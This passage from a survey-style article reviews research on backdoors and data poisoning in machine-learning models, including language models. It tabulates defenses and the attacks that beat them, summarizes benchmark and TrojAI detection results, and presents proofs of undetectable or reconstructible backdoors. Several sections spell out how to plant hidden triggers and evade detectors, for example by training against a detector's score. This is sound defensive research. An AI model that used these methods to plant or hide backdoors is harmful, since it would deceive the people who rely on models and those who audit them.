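for $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $q$ is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

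$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind reduces the last term from 30 to about 0.015 and raises $L$ to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and nothing changes.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. A model fine-tuned on outdated bird names paired with a user name acted like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to that user. Adding current bird names for other users raised this to 72%. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a white patch meant to trigger the answer "7" worked on 9.8% of digits from classes the attacker had not poisoned. Adding correctly labeled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

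Attackers had long used correctly labeled examples that nearly matched a trigger to make the trigger more specific. In this attack, the clean examples make the backdoor work, and the victim may supply them. A developer who tests a batch separately would see nothing wrong, then combine it with similar data from elsewhere. Testing the final mixture is safer, though in the German experiment it would have revealed the backdoor only to someone who happened to use the right name. Filters that analyze the whole training set, such as Spectral Signatures, avoid the specific problem of checking a batch by itself.

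The attack needs suitable conditions. With 100,000 clean lists, the 8-billion-parameter model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, as did deleting the names from the prompts. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, removing features that identify each example's source before combining datasets. Their language experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Other studies that Petrowitsch, Clarke and their colleagues cite found that attackers who anticipate a monitor of latent representations can evade it, and that filtering data by content does not reliably stop subliminal learning.

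## 2018 to 2026: How published detection claims have held up

The language-model detectors tested in late 2026 are too new to have much of a track record, but attackers have had years to work on the older defenses for image classifiers. A large review has also examined how researchers test defenses, and a US government program has run detectors on models that the detectors' inventors had never seen.

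### Eleven defenses that failed

The table lists eleven defenses, each with an attack that beat it. "Years" is the number of calendar years between the defense and the attack. The last column shows whether the attacker had more access than the defense's threat model allowed.

| Defense | Year | Assumption | Attack that beat it | Years | Extra access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 2018 | Clean fine-tuning fixes what pruning misses | Subnet replacement | 3 | No |
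| Spectral Signatures | 2018 | Poison stretches its class in one direction | Tan and Shokri's second network | 1 | Yes |
| Spectral Signatures | 2018 | Same | Hidden-trigger attack | 1 | No |
| Activation Clustering | 2018 | Poison forms its own cluster | TaCT | 1 | No |
| Neural Cleanse | 2019 | One small patch works on every image | Input-aware attack | 1 | No |
| STRIP | 2019 | The trigger overrides the rest of the image | Source-specific backdoor | 0 | No |
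| ABS | 2019 | Single neurons give the trigger away | Controlled detoxification | 1 | No |
| SCAn | 2019 | Clean images vary alike in every class | Adaptive-Patch | 3 | No |
| SPECTRE | 2021 | Poison stands out after whitening | Adaptive-Patch | 1 | No |
| ANP | 2021 | The backdoor sits in sensitive neurons | Grond | 4 | No |
| FT-SAM | 2023 | Disturbing large weights removes the backdoor | Inputs adjusted using the repaired model | 1 | Yes |
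| Khilar's weight comparison | 2026 | Weights that read the trigger change unusually | Detector's score added to the training loss | 0 | No |

Two of these defeats do not count against the original claims. Spectral Signatures protects people who train their own models on other people's data, but in Tan and Shokri's attack, the attacker controlled the training. The attack on FT-SAM needed the weights of the repaired model, which an owner can keep private.

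In the other ten cases, the attacker stayed within the access that the defense allowed for, and seven of those defeats came within a year. People use Neural Cleanse, ABS and ANP on finished models from sources they don't trust, so an attacker who controls the training is still within the access those defenses allow for. The Fine-Pruning paper even allows for an attacker who sets the weights by hand.

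Besides access, a threat model may also limit the kinds of trigger a defense claims to handle. STRIP and Neural Cleanse acknowledged such limits, and SPECTRE claimed success only against benchmark attacks. These claims still hold when read narrowly, but the defenses protect against fewer attackers than a casual reader might think. Spectral Signatures made a broader claim, which failed within a year when an attacker who changed only the data got past the filter.

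Some of the defeats were also only partial. SPECTRE, for example, caught most of the poisoned samples from Adaptive-Patch in a larger network. The table includes only defenses that failed, so it cannot show what share of all defenses would fail.

### How researchers tested 183 defenses

Abad and colleagues collected their 183 papers almost entirely from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at AI conferences, which published nearly three quarters of the papers, and about 67% at security conferences.

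The review's own count contradicts its introduction, which says that defenses are almost never tested against attackers who know about them. The count may still make the field look more careful than it is, because it records only whether a paper considered an adaptive attacker, not how strong the attack was. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had come with an adaptive evaluation.

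The tests were narrow in other ways. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on the tiny images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset with its 1,000 classes. (The review's conclusion makes the much stronger claim that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10.) Most papers tested between one and five attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were, so it is hard to tell whether a defense was tested against an attack that hides in the image, in the latent representations or in the weights.

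About 80% of the papers came with source code, so other researchers can check many of the claims. Abad and colleagues checked claims for 16 defenses, using three datasets, four network designs and five attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Narcissus. They completed 2,798 runs, not counting those for Neural Cleanse and another trigger-inversion method, which took more than 170 days of computing time.

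No defense did well on all three datasets. On MNIST, PDB, which plants its own protective backdoor, kept clean accuracy at about 99% and the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, only MetaSift, which tries to pick out clean training data, combined an ASR of at most 1% with a usable accuracy of 66% to 80%. The other methods left the backdoor working, made the model unusable or did not finish.

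The table gives averages for CIFAR-100 across attacks and networks. The first column of results is for unpoisoned training data.

| Defense | Clean accuracy, no attack | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 95.3% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| MetaSift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 68.3% |

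MetaSift, the only defense that succeeded on ImageNet, made the model almost useless on CIFAR-100 even when there was no attack. I-BAU also did far more damage than in its original tests. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defense, the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of the defenses, so a paper that reports a single run may have reported a lucky one.

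The team used each defense's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defenses look worse than they are. An owner who saw an accuracy of 12.6% would change the settings. But an owner cannot measure the attack success rate of an unknown trigger, so they would have no reason to adjust a defense that kept accuracy high but left the backdoor in place.

All the defenses also faced the same five attacks, none tailored to a particular defense. The runs therefore show how well the defenses carry over to new datasets and networks, but not how they would do against an adaptive attacker, although the introduction describes some of the attacks as adaptive.

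### TrojAI's hidden test models

Researchers who evaluate their own defense also choose the test. In TrojAI, research teams instead submitted their detectors as self-contained software, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues count 24 rounds of detection tests, which started with image classifiers and later included language models. In each round, the teams could study a set of training models. A public leaderboard showed their scores on a hidden test set, and the evaluators kept a further holdout set for the best detectors.

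The hidden models exposed failures that the teams' own tests would have missed. In the image round of February 2021, three early submissions from one team scored very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Published results for the training models alone would have made these detectors look excellent. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the target for the round. The evaluators also checked whether teams had learned about the test set from repeated submissions. They found no sign of this, since scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set.

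Detectors that did well on hidden models from one round did not always do well on the next. The evaluators took detectors from three rounds of image classifiers, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors from the middle round did well on that round and poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors improved over time, and some of its last ones did well on two rounds and reasonably well on the third.

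A hidden test is also limited by the models in it. The February 2021 round had 288 models, while the settings that the evaluators could vary allowed about 900 million combinations. For a language-model round in 2024, the evaluators accepted only backdoors with an ASR above 95%. Four teams' detectors reached an AUROC of 100% on these models. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the AUROC fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. Weaker backdoors also made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median AUROC fell by less than 5 points.

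Detection also depended on how the evaluators planted the backdoor. They trained linear probes on labeled examples to recognize triggered inputs in 40 language models. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 99.8% when they had trained the model to give the attacker's response right after the trigger, but 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. A benchmark with only the first kind of backdoor would make probes look nearly perfect.

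The teams mostly settled on two approaches to detection, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis is faster and needs much less computation, but Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion was arguably more successful in the competition, especially as the models grew. They consider traditional detection methods unworkable for today's large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

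Both approaches can also flag a model that nobody has tampered with. A classifier that has seen cows mostly in fields may learn to label any grassy picture "cow", and an attacker could exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". Flagging one is a false alarm if the goal is to detect sabotage, but not if it is to decide whether the model is safe to use. Reese and colleagues write that statistical techniques and patch attacks helped the program overcome these false alarms, but they also list distinguishing natural from planted triggers as a goal for future research.

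In its last year, TrojAI also tested removal. It scored each method by its fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair lowers the ASR from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so a method loses points if it lowers that model's accuracy.

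On image classifiers, simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. A method that corrects the model's activations while it runs had a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the program's final report gives both figures). But it doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor is still there if someone runs the model without the correction. The method had also learned from 288 other models, half of them with patch triggers, and might do worse on a different kind of backdoor.

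Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still unsolved. Defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. A high fidelity score does not provide that certainty, because it measures the attack success rate of a trigger that the evaluators already know.

TrojAI's results are better evidence than a team's report on its own detector, but the program mainly tested whether detectors generalize. Many early rounds used simple attacks, and Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers among the threats that future defenses still have to address.

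### When defenders attack their own work

Researchers who propose a defense usually have to test it against adaptive attacks themselves. Two recent papers show how much the quality of these tests can vary.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to help clean poisoned datasets. The defense treats as suspect the 10% of images whose labels CLIP scores as least plausible. It adds the 10% that the victim's own model fits best early in training, since models tend to learn triggers quickly. The defender then trains the model to forget the suspect images while relearning the ones that look clean. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%.

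Xu and colleagues used two existing attacks for the adaptive test. One puts partial or faint triggers on correctly labeled images, much like Adaptive-Blend. The other combines features from two classes in one image and labels it as a third class. Across five versions of these attacks, the attack success rate was 77.7% to 100% without the defense and 0.3% to 2.4% with it.

Both attacks clearly worked on undefended models, so it was the defense that stopped them. But the second attack was a weak test. Xu and colleagues explain that CLIP may not be able to tell which of the two mixed classes an image shows, but it still rates the third class as implausible, so the false label stands out. The tests don't include a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker downloads CLIP, scores every image and poisons only those for which the target label already looks plausible.

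The published results suggest that an adaptive attack might work. On a dataset of house numbers, CLIP recognized only 13.4% of the digits, not much better than chance, and one ordinary attack kept a 100% attack success rate despite the defense.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that adds a small side branch to the network during training. (A different Zhu developed FT-SAM.) Triggers are usually simpler than real objects, so the side branch tends to learn the backdoor first. Extra terms in the loss keep the main network from learning it too, and the defender discards the branch after training.

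Zhu and colleagues did design attacks against their own defense. In each of three attacks, the attacker trains a stand-in network and adds faint noise to the poisoned images, adjusted for a particular purpose:

| Purpose of the noise | ASR before the defense | ASR with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poison slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keep the side branch from learning it | 99.84% | 0.01% |
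| Make poisoned and clean images look alike inside the model | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The pre-defense figures appear to come from the attacker's stand-in network, which trained while the attacker was still adjusting the noise. The defended network started from new random weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the noise does not transfer well between training runs. If so, it might have failed on a new network even without the defense. Ordinary training of a new network on the same poisoned images would have tested this, but the results do not include it.

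The defense is also sensitive to the size of its side branch, a weakness that these attacks did not use. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the branch had two blocks of layers, and WaNet's ASR was 1.3%. With one block or three, the ASR was above 80%. The input-aware attack's ASR was 1.1% with two blocks, 86% with one and 65% with three. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which size works.

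A convincing test needs an attack that works and targets the defense. One team used working attacks that were not aimed at the defense, and the other targeted the defense with attacks that may not work.

The two papers also report different results for older defenses. DBD, a 2022 defense, first trains the network on the images without their labels. Against the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 100% in Xu and colleagues' test and 3.8% in Zhu and colleagues'. Both used 18-layer networks of similar design, but the poison rates were 5% and 10%, and other settings may have differed. In the CLIP paper, each of the eight older defenses left at least one attack with an ASR above 87%, while the new defense stopped all eleven attacks. Such comparisons are a reason to doubt the older claims, but the team behind the new defense chose the attacks and the settings.

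### Results that nobody publishes

Failed attacks are rarely published, so the literature contains many broken defenses and few cases in which outsiders tried hard to break a defense and gave up. The month of failed attempts against SCAn is public only because SCAn's inventors described it in their own paper.

This makes defenses look easier to beat than they are. Suppose 20 teams attack the same defense and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

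$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Readers would probably see one or two successful attacks and none of the roughly 18 failures, so they might conclude that any competent attacker could succeed. But one repeatable attack within the threat model is enough to refute a claim of protection, however many others failed. Once the successful team has published its method, later attackers can copy it without needing the same luck.

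Missing results from defenders do more harm than those from attackers, because a claim that a defense works also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Researchers who break their own defense may have nothing left to publish, while those who stop after a few weak attempts can report that it resisted adaptive attacks. Khilar is an exception, having published a detector together with an attack that defeats it. Researchers also choose which existing attacks to test against, and the review found that they mostly choose old ones.

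Researchers who design attacks can also choose their test conditions. Pang and colleagues evaded a noisier version of STRIP than its inventors used. Each of the 12 attacks tested in the Grond paper failed against at least one defense.

A defense with no published defeat is the hardest to judge, because it may be strong or may have attracted little attention. Confusion training looked strong in its inventors' tests in 2022, but in 2025 it missed most of Grond's poisoned images at a low poison rate, even though Grond was designed mainly to survive pruning and fine-tuning.

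## 2022 to 2026: Proofs about detection and whether attackers have the advantage

The record of broken defenses suggests that attackers have a built-in advantage. They can usually design an attack around a detector that researchers have already published, and they need to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack. They can also test their models against a public detector before releasing them. If the detector misses one backdoored model in ten, more or less at random, an attacker can keep training models until one passes and publish only that one.

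Experiments can't show whether attackers' advantage is permanent, because someone could still invent a better detector. Since 2022, researchers have looked for proofs instead. Some proofs show that nobody can find certain backdoors, and others show that a defender can always reconstruct or remove certain backdoors. These results don't conflict, because they concern different attackers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

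In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a service to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest service could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved when a few digits are changed in a secret way, then sell that secret to applicants.

They define two kinds of undetectability, black-box and white-box. A black-box test can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a white-box test has access to everything, including the training data and weights. A backdoor is undetectable in either sense if no efficient test of that kind can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial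 in the size of the problem.

Their black-box backdoor works on any model. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a routine that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's output if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, finding even one input that sets off the backdoor would require forging a signature. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. However, a defender who reads the model's code may notice the routine that checks signatures.

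The white-box backdoor is harder to build. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and fixed, and training chooses only the $w_i$. The attacker follows this procedure exactly on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. In a simplified version of the attack, they pick a secret key $k$ and draw each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Because $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

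The $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know $k$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test that distinguished the two could also be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers assume are hard. Filters such as Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE would therefore fail here unless they could be used to solve those problems.

This guarantee is strong, but it applies to an unusual kind of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a clear standard for what a clean model looks like. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a pretrained network. The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who compares one triggered input with the original can read off $k$ and use it on other inputs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*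 (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can fool this model with even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, which means the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a client who fine-tunes the model as a precaution. They proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network corrects errors in its own weights, so changing a single weight has no effect and every gradient is zero. But a client who tried to teach the model something new would notice that it learned nothing.

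Later work has tried to extend the proofs to more realistic networks. One approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This approach works for arbitrary networks in theory but is still impractical. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends one of the 2022 arguments to pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* has a proof for an idealized setting but not for trained networks, because that would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

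### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a stronger result for some deep networks. They measured the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the most that any test's flagging rate can differ between the two. At a distance of 0.02, a test that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 7% of backdoored ones. This limit holds even if the test has access to every weight and unlimited computing power.

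The first layer of their network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $A$ of random numbers with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. It has fewer rows than columns, so it compresses the input, and training never changes it. An honest trainer simply draws $A$ at random. The attacker works in a different order:

1. The attacker picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ numbers, each either +1 or −1.
2. The attacker draws each row of $A$ at random, but only from rows whose product with $z$ is almost zero.
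3. The attacker trains the rest of the network as usual.

Because $Az$ is almost zero, $A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$, so the model gives nearly the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$.

The matrix doesn't look suspicious because there are $2^n$ possible lists $z$. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, nearly every random matrix has many of them for which $Az$ is almost zero. The attacker's method favors matrices with more of these solutions, in exact proportion to their number, but that number varies little between matrices. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most

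$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

and the attacker can bring two outputs closer together than anyone without $z$ by a factor of at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. With $m = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the square root in the first formula is 0.1, while $2^{n/m}$ is about $10^{30}$. Finding a suitable $z$ for a given matrix is hard if Learning With Errors is hard, an assumption behind much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, as Bogdanov and colleagues explain.

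This backdoor lets the attacker change an input while the output stays almost the same, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. It cannot make a model label a frog "airplane". The proof also requires inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The requirement on later layers excludes most ordinary classifiers, because their final layer compresses many numbers into a few class scores.

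Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the attack on a model that turns small pictures of clothing into latent representations. Its first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ was 0.57, and the proof guarantees little at that size. They left a precise estimate of the distance for future work. In a separate test with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the planted $z$ gave an $Az$ of length about $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. Backdoors this strong are outside the theorem because a test with unlimited computing power could detect them, though practical tests may still fail.

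### When a trigger is also a natural feature

An attacker may not need cryptography to make poisoned data hard to identify. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model toward "cat". Without prior information about cats or hats, a filter has no basis for classifying the hats as sabotage rather than a real feature of cats. An attacker can also use a natural trojan, which is a trigger the model learns from unaltered training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

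Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Similarly, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that unless the number of possible data values is very small, no universal detector can work without some knowledge of the attacker, whether explicit or built into its design. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

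The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If $g(k)$ is the model's average score on images with a feature when $k$ of the training images have it, the strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

If the score for "cat" on pictures with hats rises from 0.40 to 0.43 when the training set gains one more hat, the hat feature's strength is 0.03. Their filter removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and they proved that it works when the assumption holds. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would also make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to remove the planted one first. Someone looking for sabotage might disagree. An attacker who accepts a weak backdoor could also evade the filter if the data contains stronger natural features.

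### Poisoning as a form of learning

The best theoretical result for defenders against data poisoning appeared in October 2026. Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs trigger it. Some cryptographic rules are easy to apply with a secret key but practically impossible to work out without it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot plant such a rule through the labels of poisoned data.

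Suppose the attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of $m$ examples, labeled as triggered or not, and the backdoor works. A defender with $m$ labeled examples of their own can run the same training and check how the resulting model reacts to a new input $x$:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

$B$ is 1 if the model gives the attacker's response and 0 otherwise. The function $h_S$ is then an approximate copy of the attacker's rule, with the same error rates as a backdoor trained on that data. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't either, and the backdoor won't work. The defender can learn any rule that the attacker's training can, with no more examples than the attacker used.

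Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights and added the results, and the list was triggered if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows how accurately each side's model applied the rule to new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

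| Attacker's rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Both rules were secret, but only the easy one produced a working backdoor, and the defender could reconstruct it. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but only by memorizing them. In three attacks from the literature, whose triggers were based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

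### What "reconstructible" leaves open

The proof assumes the defender has labeled examples of triggered inputs, which someone who merely suspects a backdoor usually doesn't have. Kaneko tried to get them by running Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method, on the backdoored model and labeling its suggestions by how the model responded. The search had access to the response the attacker wanted. When the trigger was one or two strings, the defender did as well as with the true labels. When the input had to contain three to eight strings at once, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

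The defender also has to know how the attacker trained the model and be able to afford similar training. Many organizations can fine-tune a model with 9 billion parameters, but few could repeat the pretraining of a large one. An algorithm that is "efficient" in the sense of running in polynomial time can still be far too expensive to run.

The theorem doesn't cover every poisoning attack, because it assumes that the attacker's training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. Adaptive-Blend uses weaker triggers in training than in the attack, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. That doesn't make Adaptive-Blend cryptographically secure, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves that security by exploiting such a mismatch.

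Reconstructing the rule is also different from detecting a backdoor, but recovering even part of a trigger can be useful. In six small models, Khilar took the token found by comparing weights and deleted it from every prompt, which reduced the average ASR from 100% to 5%. Editing the weights to suppress the token's effect instead reduced it to 10%.

### Recognizing a trigger at run time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the attacker much more power. Their attacker can replace the whole model, and the defender has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

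1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

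The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look alike. With unlimited computing time, the best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its complexity. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible labeling. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, so a strange answer on one input is no evidence of tampering.

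The defender learns what the function normally does from a small random sample of its answers, then predicts the answer on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it probably misses every input the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. The proof sketch limits the chance of failure to about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and one changed input in a million, that is 1.5%. If $d$ were 10 million, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% would require that the attacker changed fewer than one input in 15 billion. For large neural networks, the guarantee therefore covers only backdoors that hardly ever affect ordinary inputs.

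This defense can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some classes, such as decision trees when all inputs are equally likely, defense is easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series. The defender can therefore reject any input that leads to one.

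If secure obfuscation exists, an attacker can backdoor a general program of moderate size by changing its answer on a single input and then obfuscating the program. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing at detecting the backdoor, even when given the full program and the trigger.

The game leaves out a common kind of attack, in which the attacker chooses a trigger that rarely occurs naturally, such as a sticker or phrase. The game's trigger is instead a random input from the ordinary distribution.

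### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The idea behind these methods comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user can still compute 7 + 5 reliably without knowing which inputs those are. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 7 + 40 and 5 − 40, which should return 47 and 65. The user then asks for 47 + 65, which should return 12. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

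Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models that predict numbers. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defender can replace a suspicious input with several random ones that look ordinary and calculate the answer from the model's responses. An attacker who corrupted the responses to many ordinary inputs would lower the model's accuracy, so most of the responses should be sound. This method only requires querying the model. For another group of functions, including shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entirely clean model.

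In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a simpler remedy, which adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change made by the trigger, so an attacker who knows the noise level can defeat it with a larger trigger. The later method avoids this weakness by querying inputs that may be far from the suspicious one.

Its guarantee relies on an assumption about the task rather than the model, so an attacker can't break that assumption by tampering with the weights. But tasks such as recognizing objects or answering questions are not close to simple polynomials. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. The method guarantees that the final answer will be essentially the same with or without a backdoor, but that answer may still be wrong.

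### Which attacker each proof covers

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | Weights and labeled triggers | Defender can rebuild the rule |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The model's code | Queries only | Nobody without the key can find a trigger |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | No efficient test works |
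| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers used in training | Weights and unlimited computing power | No test does much better than guessing |
| Christiano and colleagues, complexity bound | The whole function, but not the trigger | The function, the input and unlimited computing power | Defender wins if the backdoor changes few enough inputs |
| Christiano and colleagues, obfuscation | The whole function, but not the trigger | The function and the input | No efficient defender beats guessing |
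| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | The whole model and the input | Queries and, for some methods, clean data | Defender can remove the backdoor if the task is simple enough |

The cryptographic impossibility proofs apply only to an attacker who chooses the weights, the code or the random numbers. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web controls none of these. The arguments of Khaddaj, Pichler and their colleagues apply to poisoned data, but they don't contradict Kaneko, who assumes a defender who already has examples marked as containing the trigger.

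These results do not cover many of the strongest practical attacks. Grond's attacker controlled training, and Khilar's most damaging attacker added the detector's score to the loss. Neither attack comes with a proof that better detectors will fail, and no theorem guarantees that a defender without triggered examples can find such a backdoor.

The case that attackers have a structural advantage is therefore strongest when people accept finished models from someone they don't trust. Even there, the proofs for realistic networks are incomplete. When people train their own models on other people's data, no theorem shows that the attacker has a lasting advantage.

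### Who really moves last

Attackers move second only if they can still change the attack after seeing the defense. A poisoned dataset or backdoored model stays fixed once it is published, so a defender can examine it years later with a detector that didn't exist at the time. Confusion training relies on this advantage for the defender. The advantage is smaller when people use a model immediately, since the attack may do its damage before a better detector exists.

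A client who controls training can also close the gap that both white-box constructions use, either by supplying the random numbers or by having several servers generate them together so that no single server decides the result. The trainer would still need to provide the kind of cryptographic proof that Hong and colleagues proposed. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a client who relies on the provider's expertise to choose the procedure.

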